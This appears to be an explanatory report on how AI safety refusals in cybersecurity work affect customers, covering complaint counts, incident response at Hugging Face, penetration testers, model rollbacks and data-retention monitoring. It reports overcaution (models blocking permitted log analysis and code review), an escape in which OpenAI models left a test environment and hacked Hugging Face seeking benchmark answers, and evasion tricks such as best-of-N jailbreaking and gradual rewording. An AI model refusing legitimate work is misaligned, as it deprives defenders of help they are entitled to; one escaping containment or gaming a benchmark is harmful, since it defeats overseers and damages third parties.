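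The overall block rate can also fall while the rate for one group rises. The launch figure predates Anthropic's stricter cyber classifier in July and its biology update in August. The average across all users may well have fallen that summer while programmers and security teams were blocked more often than in June.

Anthropic says on a help page about Fable 5 and 5.1 that it wants fewer false positives "than there are today", and it warns on another that approved security users may still have permitted work blocked. Neither statement helps a customer estimate how often permitted work will be blocked.

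Some limits would not show up in a block rate. In November 2026 the developer Pietro Schirano accused Claude models of sabotaging machine-learning research. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson, who replied that the company doesn't degrade such answers when the model is running, but had "limited some AI research skills in training" for Fable 5.2. A model whose skills were limited this way gives worse answers without triggering a classifier. If a developer did the same to a security skill, its block rate would look better because users would get poor answers instead of refusals.

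### What complaints add

Users complain about particular tasks, so complaints can reveal problems that an average hides. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which it presented as a notable improvement for difficult software engineering. Many programmers use such models through Claude Code and report its faults on GitHub. The technology news site The Register counted the public reports there about refusals, which rose from a handful a month in late 2025 to more than 30 in April, according to SC Media.

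According to SC Media, users said the new classifier had flagged work including standard software conversations, structural biology and cybersecurity teaching materials. The Register's cases included Golden Richard, a textbook author. In another account from that month, *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code for interesting patterns in the new configuration options for git hooks, which are scripts that a version-control system runs automatically. Claude Code replied that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy.

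The increase is evidence that something changed, but Opus 4.7 can't explain all of it. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported on April 6, ten days before the model's release, that Claude Code had begun to block exploit development and vulnerability analysis that had worked days earlier. A monthly count combines those blocks with the ones that followed the release. The 30 complaints therefore can't all be attributed to the new model, and returning to Opus 4.6 wouldn't necessarily have solved the problem for everyone.

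Thirty complaints is also a tiny number for a widely used product, and nobody knows how many refusals each one represents. Some people will have reported blocks elsewhere, where a count on GitHub would miss them. *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes blocks on requests as simple as changing a flag from true to false or writing "Hello, world!". The author entered the model's name as "claude-opus-4-5 (opus 4.7)", so it isn't certain which version was involved.

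The number of complaints also depends on how visible the refusals are. A block by the new classifier produced an error message that a user could copy into a report or search for online, whereas a model that just gives vague advice leaves the user with nothing so obvious to report. Complaints could rise when a developer replaces vague refusals with explicit ones, even if the number of refusals stays the same.

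Software bugs, rather than caution, probably caused some of the blocks. In *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, thezvi reports outright bugs at launch as well as strange refusals "in places they don't belong". But thezvi called the model the most intelligent in its class and planned to use it for coding, so a user with a justified complaint about refusals may still keep using it.

A correctly reported refusal may come from a limit that wasn't designed for security. In November 2026 users reported that Claude Opus 5.5 was blocking reverse engineering, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning*. Malware analysts and people copying commercial games both take finished programs apart, so a new limit on copying games could also stop an analyst. The analyst's complaint would belong in a count of lost security work, but loosening the cyber classifier might not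 help.

### How much a refusal costs

Tests, block rates and complaint counts don't measure what people lose when a model refuses them. A University of Virginia academic tried several biology questions on Opus 4.7 the day after its release and got refusals. Claude then offered to put the same question to the older Sonnet 4, which answered, according to *Weekly Recap (April 17, 2026)*. The academic apparently lost a few seconds and whatever the newer model would have added. The security researchers in PiunikaWeb's report lost much more. If earlier material in a conversation had triggered the classifier, it could reject even a simple follow-up, and the researchers had to start the whole session again.

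On Cursor's bug report form, users state whether the problem stops them from using the product. The user who posted about blocked code changes answered "sometimes". This is a crude measure, but it reflects the disruption to the user's work better than a count of error messages does.

Campbell and colleagues describe a correlation between each team's refusal rate and its competition score in their methods, but don't report it in their results. It would have been hard to interpret anyway, because stronger teams may ask about more advanced attacks and get more refusals while still scoring well. To measure how much refusals hurt the teams, the researchers would have needed to follow what each student did next. A student who got no help with hardening a server might have found the right setting by hand in five minutes, or left the server open until the attackers got in.

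## What have security teams done when a model refused?

Security teams that have spoken publicly about refusals mostly kept the model and moved the refused task elsewhere. Whether this counts against the safeguard depends partly on whether the refusal came from a classifier error, the safety margin or the policy itself.

### Responding to a break-in

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of its systems through a malicious dataset, which ran code on a machine that processes uploads. Over a weekend the agent stole credentials and spread to several internal computer clusters.

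The security team then had to reconstruct what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions. Hugging Face used AI agents to go through the whole log, rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

These agents first ran on hosted models, but they had to submit real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the servers that directed the attack, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face didn't name the providers until it published a technical report on July 27. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the team had tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work." Open Source For You (2026) says that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol declined too, but Forlini's account of the report mentions only Anthropic's models.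 If Opus also refused, the usual fallback from Fable to Opus would not have solved the problem.

The team moved the analysis to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran the model on Hugging Face's own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face says another benefit was that the attack data and the credentials in it never left the company. Some security teams would choose a local model for that reason alone, but Hugging Face tried the hosted models first, so it was evidently willing to send them the data and switched because of the refusals.

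Hugging Face gave no date for moving the work back. It advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, so the change is probably permanent, at least as a precaution. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its programme for vetted defenders, according to Open Source For You, so it has another option next time.

Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, writes that changing models delayed the response, but doesn't say by how long. The delay lasted from the first blocked request to the first useful answer from GLM-5.2, which could have been twenty minutes or most of a day. The comparison between hours and days is between AI analysis and slower methods, so it shows the value of having any model that will do the work, not how much time the refusals took.

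Anthropic lists log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering as benign, so its policy allowed this work. The remaining explanations are classifier error and the safety margin. Classifier error seems more likely, because a request full of live exploit code looks so much like an attack that a slightly looser setting probably would have blocked it too. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's engineers describing the problem in similar terms: "Their safety guardrails treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one." The safety margin may have contributed, since the team did this work about two weeks after Fable 5 returned with its stricter classifier.

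The models in the student competition refused no requests about log analysis. Hugging Face was also analysing logs, but its agents submitted working attack code in bulk. A model could therefore refuse nothing when its developer tests it on ordinary logs, yet still block a customer who is under attack.

Hugging Face has a commercial interest in this story because its business depends on open models. Four days after the first disclosure, its site carried a guide to running an open model for cyber defence, Boudier's *Be Ready Before the Attack* (2026). The chip maker Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools, citing the same frustration. The technology newsletter Platformer regards the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort. Hugging Face's commercial interest is a reason to be careful about the lesson it draws, but little reason to doubt that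 the refusals happened. The company also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", which it would have had little reason to add if it only wanted to sell open models.

The intruders at Hugging Face were OpenAI's own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, which had escaped from a test environment and were looking for the answers to a benchmark. Cisco Talos says that OpenAI had deliberately removed the safeguards for the test. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face had guessed that the attacker used either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open one, and had contrasted its own blocked work with an attacker whom no usage policy restrained. Ordinary criminals don't have an unreleased model with its safeguards removed, so the case is poor evidence that refusals fail to slow attackers, though it is still good evidence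 that they can slow defenders down.

In October 2026, OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, dealt with a breach of its Console. The breach may have exposed users' API keys for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Gemini, according to *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026). An API key works like a password for a paid service, so a thief can run up a customer's bill until someone cancels the key. OpenCode ran into model refusals during the attack, and OpenAI later gave it less restricted access.

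That is closer to a repaired relationship than to a departure. Because OpenCode's users bring keys from several suppliers, it could probably have switched to another model easily, and it has some interest in showing that nobody should depend on just one. Whether the refusal was a mistake depends on what OpenCode asked for. Refusing to read logs to find out which keys had leaked would probably be a classifier error, but the developer may well have intended the model to refuse to reproduce the attack. In both emergencies OpenAI loosened access after the attack, too late to help with the urgent part.

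### Testing whether a flaw matters

Penetration testers and vulnerability researchers have a different complaint, because developers deliberately block much of their work. The news site TechCrunch interviewed several of them in July 2026, and OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* summarises its report. *À force de verrouiller leurs IA, OpenAI et Anthropic font fuir les chercheurs* (2026), from the French site Begeek, gives a fuller account.

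Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security consultancy NCC Group, explained why a tester has to attack a flaw to know whether it matters. Suppose a scan of a company's software finds a mistake in the code that opens uploaded images. An attacker may be unable to reach that code because another part of the program rejects malformed files first. The mistake may matter only under a rare setting, or it may crash the program without letting anyone take control of it. Reading the code often won't settle this, so the tester writes a controlled attack and runs it on a copy of the system. If the attack works, the tester knows what an intruder would gain and how urgent the repair is. After the repair, the tester runs the attack again to check that it fails.

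A model that finds flaws but refuses to exploit them can leave a team with a long list of possible problems and no way to rank them. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same complaints, adds that models refuse even when the software's owner has authorised the work.

Anley also said that nobody can neatly separate offensive from defensive requests, and compared the tool to a hammer, which can build a house or hurt someone. This is fair, but it also explains the developer's reluctance. Anthropic meant to block high-risk dual-use activities, including writing exploits, so these refusals follow its policy. NCC Group, which knows this kind of testing well and earns money from it, complained about the refusals, but neither Begeek nor InternetUA reports that it replaced a model.

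Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat and founded the conference Offensive AI Con, described inconsistent answers and limits that changed almost daily, even in programmes for approved users. He said researchers lose time trying to get the model to answer when they should be analysing a flaw, and that this pushes serious researchers towards models such as GLM, which they can download and run without anyone's approval.

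Thompson is talking about the profession. Begeek doesn't say how many researchers have switched, whether RemoteThreat is one of them, or whether those who switched still use Claude or ChatGPT for other work. Thompson also wants developers to open up access and punish abuse afterwards, and a story about departing researchers supports that case.

The blocks on exploit writing are policy, but InternetUA reports that an identical request may get a full answer, a shortened one or a refusal on different days. A fixed rule wouldn't produce that inconsistency. Perhaps the developer had adjusted a classifier, or perhaps the request was so borderline that small differences in the rest of the conversation decided the outcome. A team can plan around a task that a model always refuses, but when the model refuses only on some days, the team finds out halfway through a job.

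Crowdfense buys and sells exploits for flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Its chief technology officer, Paolo Stagno, said that the team uses leading hosted models for reverse engineering, but looks for vulnerabilities and writes exploits on local models to keep that work secret. An unknown flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, and Crowdfense doesn't want one to leak through a cloud service or end up in a future model's training data. InternetUA introduces the company just after saying that some teams move to open models when a cloud service refuses them again, so readers could easily mistake Crowdfense for one of those teams.

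Stagno also called the programmes for approved users infantilising. But Crowdfense would probably still keep its most valuable work on its own machines if Anthropic and OpenAI dropped every restriction, which would reduce *r*, its loss from refusals in the earlier inequality, to zero.

The same safeguards can affect some researchers much more than others. One, who works for a maker of smartphone components and spoke anonymously, said the tools become almost useless once they detect security work, unless the user has been admitted to Anthropic's programme. Another, Giuseppe Cali, doesn't use AI to find or exploit flaws at all, and prefers to use it to understand code and build supporting tools. An AI developer might see little exploit work from either researcher, but refusals would be the reason only for the first.

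Anthropic and OpenAI may not have been free to choose a looser policy. Platformer writes that the Trump administration forced the companies to limit their models' cybersecurity capabilities as a condition of releasing them. If so, a penetration tester who leaves because of those limits is reacting partly to the government's caution. The tester loses just as much, but the developer couldn't fix that by retraining a classifier or changing its mind.

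### Reviewing one's own code

Most companies don't write exploits professionally, but many want to know whether their own software is safe. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and co-founder of the online course company Coursera, describes such a case in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (Ng, 2026). Ng had recently helped release OpenWorker, an open-source agent that does office work such as preparing documents and sending messages. Its team regularly asks coding agents to look for security problems in it.

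For one review, the team tried Claude Code, running Fable 5, and OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol. Codex mapped out possible attacks fairly well but refused to go beyond a certain point. Claude Code's safeguards flagged the request, and it seems to have offered to continue with a less capable model. The team instead ran the review in OpenWorker itself, using two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

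According to Ng, this let the team make progress and gain confidence in its system's security. The letter doesn't list the flaws the open models found, so readers can't tell whether Fable 5 would have found more. It also covers only one review and gives no indication that the team stopped using Claude Code or Codex for ordinary programming.

Ng could think of no security benefit in refusing to help people find flaws in their own code, but refusing might hinder attackers. OpenWorker's code is public, so an attacker could download it, claim to be its author and make the same request. Refusing helps less if the attacker can get the answer from GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, and the team's experience suggests that an attacker could get at least some of it from them.

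Anthropic seems to have reached a similar view. In July it still blocked many low-risk searches of this kind, but with Fable 5.1 it let any user look for flaws in source code. Claude Code's refusal therefore probably fell within the part of the safety margin that Anthropic later removed.

Codex's refusal looks more like policy. InternetUA says that OpenAI permits finding and initially assessing vulnerabilities but asks for further approval for riskier tasks, such as developing exploits in a controlled setting. Codex stopped after mapping the attacks, roughly where such a rule would start to apply.

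Ng has an obvious interest in the outcome. In the letter, Ng reports that two rival products failed at a job that Ng's own product finished, then urges readers to keep defending open models in Washington. The account is still useful because it names the task, the tools and roughly where each one stopped.

A similar claim that circulated that month is much less well supported. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks cited a developer who had used Kimi K3 to fix 15 critical security bugs for $250 after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. Fixing bugs is benign under Anthropic's rules, so if the story is accurate, classifier errors or the safety margin probably caused Anthropic's refusals. But without the requests, readers can't check whether the developer asked only for repairs or also for working exploits. The $250 is the price of using the replacement and doesn't measure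 what the developer lost because of the refusals. If the hosted models would have cost more for the same result, the developer may even have saved money.

### Going back to an older model

Some users respond to refusals by returning to an earlier model from the same supplier. Anthropic itself was apparently recommending this in March 2026. gentic.news' *Claude Code's New Cybersecurity Guardrails* (2026) quotes a Claude Code refusal message that suggests switching to Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, if Opus 4.6 keeps refusing. The article is a weak source because it is AI-generated and relies on Reddit posts, but Claude made the same suggestion to the University of Virginia academic who tried biology questions on Opus 4.7 in April.

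Users said that Opus 4.6 had begun in late February to block several kinds of security research, including turning finished programs back into readable code, comparing software before and after a security patch, and writing a proof of concept, which is a small exploit that demonstrates a flaw. Users met the blocks even when working offline with no live target. Anthropic published its four categories only in July, for a different model, so assigning these blocks to categories is guesswork. Proofs of concept would probably fall under policy, and some of the rest under classifier error or the safety margin.

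Sending people to an older model is a sensible way to reduce harm. A weaker model gives an attacker less help, so *H* is smaller and the developer can justify answering more requests. But this makes rollback poor evidence of what customers want, because someone who types the command from an error message hasn't compared the two models and decided that the new one refuses too much to be worth using.

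The same article suggests two other ways to avoid refusals. One is to add a file to the project stating that the research is legitimate, but this may not work, since the students who mentioned authorisation in the defence competition got more refusals. The other is to begin with general questions about the code and introduce the security context gradually, which an attacker could also do. If honest researchers learn from refusals to disguise their requests, the developer will find it harder to tell them from attackers.

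*Choosing Claude Models for Enterprise Security and Compliance Workloads*, from the cloud consultancy CloudThat, documents one rollback in much more detail. It involved Site Lens, a tool that checks public websites for weak security settings without changing anything on them. The developers chose Fable 5 to get the best possible assessments. During testing, every scan switched to Opus 4.8 shortly after it started, with a warning that seemed to say Fable 5 was unavailable.

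The developers checked the session records and found that Fable 5's classifier had declined the request under the category "cyber". They then made about 40 test calls, using the whole prompt, separate sections of it and reworded versions, to find out which part was responsible. The assessment as a whole had triggered the classifier, rather than any single part, so rewriting the prompt would not have helped. This fits the results from the student competition.

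The team therefore set Site Lens to use Opus 4.8 from the start. The change has no end date. The team kept Fable 5 for work unrelated to security, and expects to apply for Mythos 5 if it needs a more capable model for scanning. CloudThat sells cloud consulting, so it benefits from looking good at diagnosing problems, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the refusals and doesn't complain about them.

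Site Lens lost almost nothing by switching to the older model, because it was already getting its answers from Opus 4.8 through the fallback. Choosing Opus 4.8 directly saved about five seconds a scan and removed a confusing warning. The refusals had taken away only whatever Fable 5 would have added. CloudThat says Opus 4.8 preserved the full scope and quality of the audit, so *r* seems to have been close to zero for this task.

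Scanning publicly accessible systems was another of the low-risk uses that Anthropic partly blocked in July, so the Site Lens refusals were probably part of the safety margin. Ng's team was apparently offered a weaker Claude model too, but turned it down, likely in part because it had built an agent that could run open models, while the developers of Site Lens had built their product around Claude. The same kind of refusal can lead one company to switch to an open-weight model and another to go back to an older version, even if it does about the same damage to both.

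### Using several models at once

Other companies have set up their systems so that one refusal matters less. In a lab exercise, ExtraHop, which sells network threat detection software, asked AI agents to check whether someone was exploiting a flaw in Windows' DNS software, which looks up the addresses of other computers. According to TechTarget, many models refused when the request named the flaw and asked for signs of active exploitation.

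ExtraHop's engineers then described the same problem as a DNS server making connections it shouldn't, and set out the investigation step by step. Most of the models completed that version, but one major model refused every version. Looking for signs of a break-in is benign under Anthropic's rules, so if a Claude model was among those that refused, the most likely cause is classifier error. Rewording worked for this task but not for Site Lens, possibly because ExtraHop could describe its investigation without mentioning an attack, whereas the purpose of Site Lens is to look for weaknesses.

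ExtraHop's engineers concluded that different models refuse different requests, which is a good reason to have more than one. The Agentic SOC Alliance, a group of 15 security vendors founded in July 2026, has proposed a design that keeps a security team's data and rules separate from the AI model, so that the team can replace the model easily. Cisco Talos describes a way to automate the replacement. A gateway sends most requests to a leading hosted model and passes any that it refuses to a smaller model that the organisation controls. The team then has to maintain two systems, and the second model may interpret a prompt differently from the first.

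Most such companies would have reasons to combine models even if no model ever refused, because different models tend to find different flaws. Palo Alto Networks, another security vendor, found that no single model detected more than 40% of the vulnerabilities in its tests, and that the major models' findings overlapped surprisingly little.

Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* reports that Aisle, a company that uses AI to find software flaws, combines proprietary models with open-source ones that it has trained on its own security expertise. Aisle found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview found one. Aisle's founder, Stanislav Fort, says this approach costs a fraction of what a brute-force search with leading models does. Axios also mentions unpredictable access to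 the newest models, several of which the US government was restricting at the time, but it doesn't mention refusals at Aisle, so it would be wrong to count Aisle among the customers that excessive caution drove away.

Once a company has a gateway, a refused request moves to another model without anyone deciding to abandon the first one. The developer sees a blocked request and perhaps a slightly smaller bill. The customer also loses much less from each refusal, which lowers *C*, the loss from wrongly refusing a legitimate request. On its own, a lower *C* would justify a stricter safeguard. But attackers can use the same open-weight models, which lowers *H* too, so the right threshold may hardly change.

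### How many left altogether?

None of the named organisations is known to have given up a supplier completely because of refusals.

| Organisation | What it did | Likely cause of the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Moved the analysis of one attack to an open-weight model | Classifier error |
| OpenCode | Got looser access from OpenAI afterwards | Depends on the request |
| NCC Group | Complained; no reported move | Policy |
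| RemoteThreat | Described other researchers moving to open-weight models | Policy, applied inconsistently |
| Crowdfense | Keeps two kinds of task on local models, for secrecy | Refusals not the reason |
| OpenWorker | Moved one security review to open-weight models | Safety margin (Claude), policy (Codex) |
| Site Lens | Returned one product to an older Claude model | Safety margin |
| ExtraHop | Reworded the request | Classifier error |
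| Aisle | Combines several models, mainly for cost | Refusals not the reason |

Three of the nine (Hugging Face, OpenWorker and Site Lens) each moved a single task because a model refused it. Site Lens stayed with Anthropic even for that task. The public record fits the expectation that developers will usually lose particular tasks, not whole customers, when their models refuse. However, some of the researchers Thompson described may have left entirely, and a company that cancels its account has little reason to write about it publicly.

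The organisations that moved to open-weight models were also unusually well prepared to switch. Cisco Talos points out that hosting such models is Hugging Face's business, and that most organisations couldn't have switched during an emergency. Ng's team had just built an agent designed to work with any model. Both had a very low *s*, the difficulty of switching, so their departures prove only that refusals caused them more than minor trouble.

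Suppose a model refuses to help two companies with an investigation that would have been worth $50,000 to each (the figures are invented). An open-weight model could provide $40,000 of that value. The first company already has the hardware and staff, so switching costs it only $5,000. It switches and nets $35,000, which is $15,000 less than if the first model had helped. Switching would cost the second company $200,000, so it stays and loses the full $50,000. The developer sees only the first company leave, although the refusal hurt the second more.

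## For what other reasons do companies block or drop a model?

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and within two days Microsoft had restricted its own employees from using it. Anthropic required customers to let it store their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, and Microsoft's lawyers wanted to review that rule first. Anthropic could keep content that broke its usage policies for up to two years, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026). None of the reports about the block mention refusals.

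Microsoft was meanwhile selling Fable 5 to customers through Foundry, its service for building software on AI models, and through its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot. Free Press Journal, which credits The Verge with breaking the story, points out the contrast. The two decisions are compatible, because customers who chose Fable 5 accepted a risk to their own records, while a Microsoft employee who pasted unreleased code into it would have put Microsoft's at risk.

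The block also caused Microsoft little disruption. TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* reports that the company told staff to use its own alternatives and that they could still use other suppliers' models. Because staff had good substitutes, even a moderate legal worry was enough to justify waiting.

Microsoft had other reasons to use less of Anthropic's software. TechRepublic, citing The Times of India, reports that the company had begun cancelling its developers' Claude Code licences and moving them to its own product, GitHub Copilot. On June 12, US export controls took Fable 5 offline for everyone, so Microsoft employees would have stopped using the model that week whatever the lawyers decided.

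The earlier condition for leaving, *r* > *s* + (*u* − *v*), has no place for a decision like Microsoft's. It needs another term, *d*, for what safety measures other than refusals cost the customer in a year. Stored records bring legal risk, for example, and identity checks take time. If *u* is now the model's value without refusals or these other costs, the company does better by leaving when

*r* + *d* > *s* + (*u* − *v*).

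Causes unrelated to safety, such as a cheaper or more capable rival, change *u* − *v*. In the earlier example, a departure meant refusals were costing the company more than $150,000 a year. If stored records cost the same company $140,000 in legal risk, it will leave once refusals cost it more than $10,000. If its contracts forbid storing the records, it will leave even if the model has never refused anything.

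### Why Anthropic wanted the records

The rule mainly affected organisations with zero data retention, an agreement that the provider will not store their requests and answers. Consumers noticed no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. The main reason for the rule, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, is that some attacks only become visible across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for instance, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards.

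OpenAI has the same concern. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in another asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A security professional might ask any of these questions.

Several questions together can be much stronger evidence that a user is an attacker than any one of them alone. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 user in 10,000 is an attacker, and that attackers are ten times as likely as honest users to ask each of five questions. A user who asks one of them has about a 0.1% chance of being an attacker. If the questions are otherwise independent, a user who asks all five has about a 91% chance.

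A developer that keeps records could therefore answer each question and still catch the person who asks all five. Without records, it has to judge each request alone, which probably pushes it towards a stricter filter. Monitoring can replace some refusals, so customers who resist it may be refused more often.

Records can also protect the customer. A blogger who discussed Anthropic's August risk report on ai.rud.is (2026) considers this the more grounded argument. A thief with a stolen account or API key can use the model to attack the systems, staff or customers of the company that owns the account. Anthropic said it had seen such attacks and had caught several only by examining multiple requests together.

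There is less evidence that the rule stopped anything on Fable 5 itself. The misuse cases in Anthropic's September threat report (2026), which covered December 2025 to August 2026, all involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one operation that targeted about 50 organisations, using an AI agent that delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Checks on single requests tend to miss this sort of attack.

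Anthropic says Fable's safeguards against cyber misuse made such attacks harder. Attackers may also have avoided a model that kept logs, or the monitoring may have missed them. And Fable 5 was available for only about nine weeks of those nine months.

By default, nobody at Anthropic could read the stored conversations. If an automated system flagged one, only a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did. On Amazon's and Google's cloud services, the records stayed with the cloud company. Customers could also accept storage for one workspace and keep zero retention in the others, so a bank could have tried Fable 5 on its least sensitive work.

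These limits did not satisfy many regulated companies. Some have rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug safety reports, and a reviewer at Anthropic is an outsider, however careful. Adding a supplier that stores data can also require a company to notify every client and change contracts, which is a lot of work just to try a new model.

### How customers changed the rule

In its August risk report, quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". The company also said that the rule posed real risks to its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, but was essential for catching sophisticated attacks.

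OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, didn't follow. On August 19, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a way to look for patterns across requests without giving OpenAI staff access to the content. Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1.

| | Anthropic's June rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
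|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the prompts and answers | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer, or OpenAI using encryption keys the customer controls | The customer, in its own cloud account |
| Who looks into an alert | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer | The customer |
| What the developer's staff learn | The flagged content | The type and severity of the activity | What the customer reports back |

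OpenAI's promise has exceptions. Under its documentation in late November, OpenAI could withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models after written notice. In cases of severe risk, its staff could then read the content its classifiers flagged. A customer that left Anthropic over the June rule would have got better terms from OpenAI, but no guarantee that they would last.

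Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says more than 100 customers helped design the safeguards. The discussions included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. The companies generally accepted the case for monitoring. They objected to where the records were stored and who could read them, and Anthropic changed both.

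Anthropic kept the monitoring. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* has a misleading headline, because companies must still keep the data for 30 days, as Techzine's *Anthropic lets companies store AI data in their own cloud* explains. Anthropic's automated systems still search it for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work and stolen credentials. Customers made the measure much less burdensome for themselves while apparently giving up little of its benefit. A better classifier similarly makes refusals less burdensome for customers while keeping most of their benefit.

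The new design's weakness is that it sends the alert to the customer, even when the customer is the attacker. That should be rare, because Anthropic offers the system only to eligible organisations, and a bank whose credentials were stolen would have good reason to investigate. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, can see the type of activity and act on it without the customer's help.

Some of the cost has also moved to customers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that a regulated company now has to staff the alert queue itself. Anthropic doesn't charge for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but the cloud provider charges for storing and moving the records.

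This is the clearest case in 2026 of customers getting a developer to change a safety measure, and they did it mostly through what Hirschman called voice. Many of the companies had never started using the models, but they told Anthropic exactly what they needed before they would buy. CX Today reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models. It gives the EU's data protection law as one reason, but that law covers personal data and doesn't simply forbid storing it, so internal policies and promises to clients probably mattered at least as much.

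Competition may have helped, but it can't have started the process. Techzine, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic had been revising the policy for several months, while OpenAI's preview came less than two weeks before Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic also had a lot of money at stake, since it earned most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to go public, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. A hundred small security consultancies with an equally good argument about refusals would probably have had much less influence.

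A temporary concession may be stronger evidence of that influence than the new system is. On September 1, Anthropic also promised eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was ready, which took nearly 12 weeks. Meanwhile, it presumably gave up monitoring across those customers' requests, only weeks after calling such monitoring essential. Anthropic was accepting some real risk to keep or win these customers. It may have judged that large, well-known companies were unlikely to misuse the model, but thieves steal credentials from large companies too.

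### How far the new system has got

Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that Anthropic opened a public beta to eligible customers on November 23. Pogorelec writes that the beta covered Anthropic's own platform and the Amazon and Google clouds, with support for Microsoft Foundry to follow. Microsoft, which had blocked the model in June over data retention, therefore couldn't yet offer the beta on its own service.

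As of December 4, Anthropic's *API and data retention* still required 30-day storage for every Fable and Mythos model from 5 to 5.2, unless the customer used the new system or had Anthropic's express permission. If a company with zero retention calls Fable 5 without either, it gets an error with instructions to turn storage on. Someone who only counts failed requests could easily record this error as a refusal.

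Customers on the new system can't submit new batches, which are large sets of requests that the model processes in the background. On the Fable and Mythos models, customers who use their own encryption keys also lose structured outputs, which force the model's answers into a fixed format. A company that depends on batches could reasonably stay with another supplier even though Anthropic has met its main demand.

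Anthropic says that the new controls leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so they don't make it refuse less. Complaints about refusals could even rise as banks and hospitals start using Fable, because their own rules had kept them from using it and encountering its classifiers.

If customers returned after September 1, it would be hard to tell why, just as it is when customers leave, because there are several possible reasons. Fable 5.1 came out that day, and CX Today quotes Anthropic as saying it had taken steps on "price, data retention, and safeguards". A returning company might have wanted the lower price, the new data storage rules, or a model that would look for flaws in its source code.

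### When the government steps in

The export controls of June 2026 took Fable 5 away from customers who were happy with it. If a company moved its work to a rival during the 19-day suspension, the move isn't evidence of what it thought of the model. The company may also have stayed with the rival afterwards, because returning would have meant paying to switch again.

Since the controls followed the Amazon researchers' report, these departures resulted from too little caution, at least in the government's view. A developer that loosens a filter to keep frustrated customers should therefore consider the risk that this will get the model suspended.

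Even a fairly small chance of a suspension can matter. A 19-day suspension deprives customers of about 5.2% of a year's use. If loosening a filter raised the chance of such a suspension by 20 percentage points, the expected loss would be about 1% of a year's use. A change that gave customers back only half a percent of the model's value would then leave them worse off, even before counting any attacks it made possible.

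The US Department of Defense is the best-known customer to turn against Anthropic, but its case is harder to classify. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems. The Next Web (2026) describes the dispute in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

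Court rulings on the designation have been mixed. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

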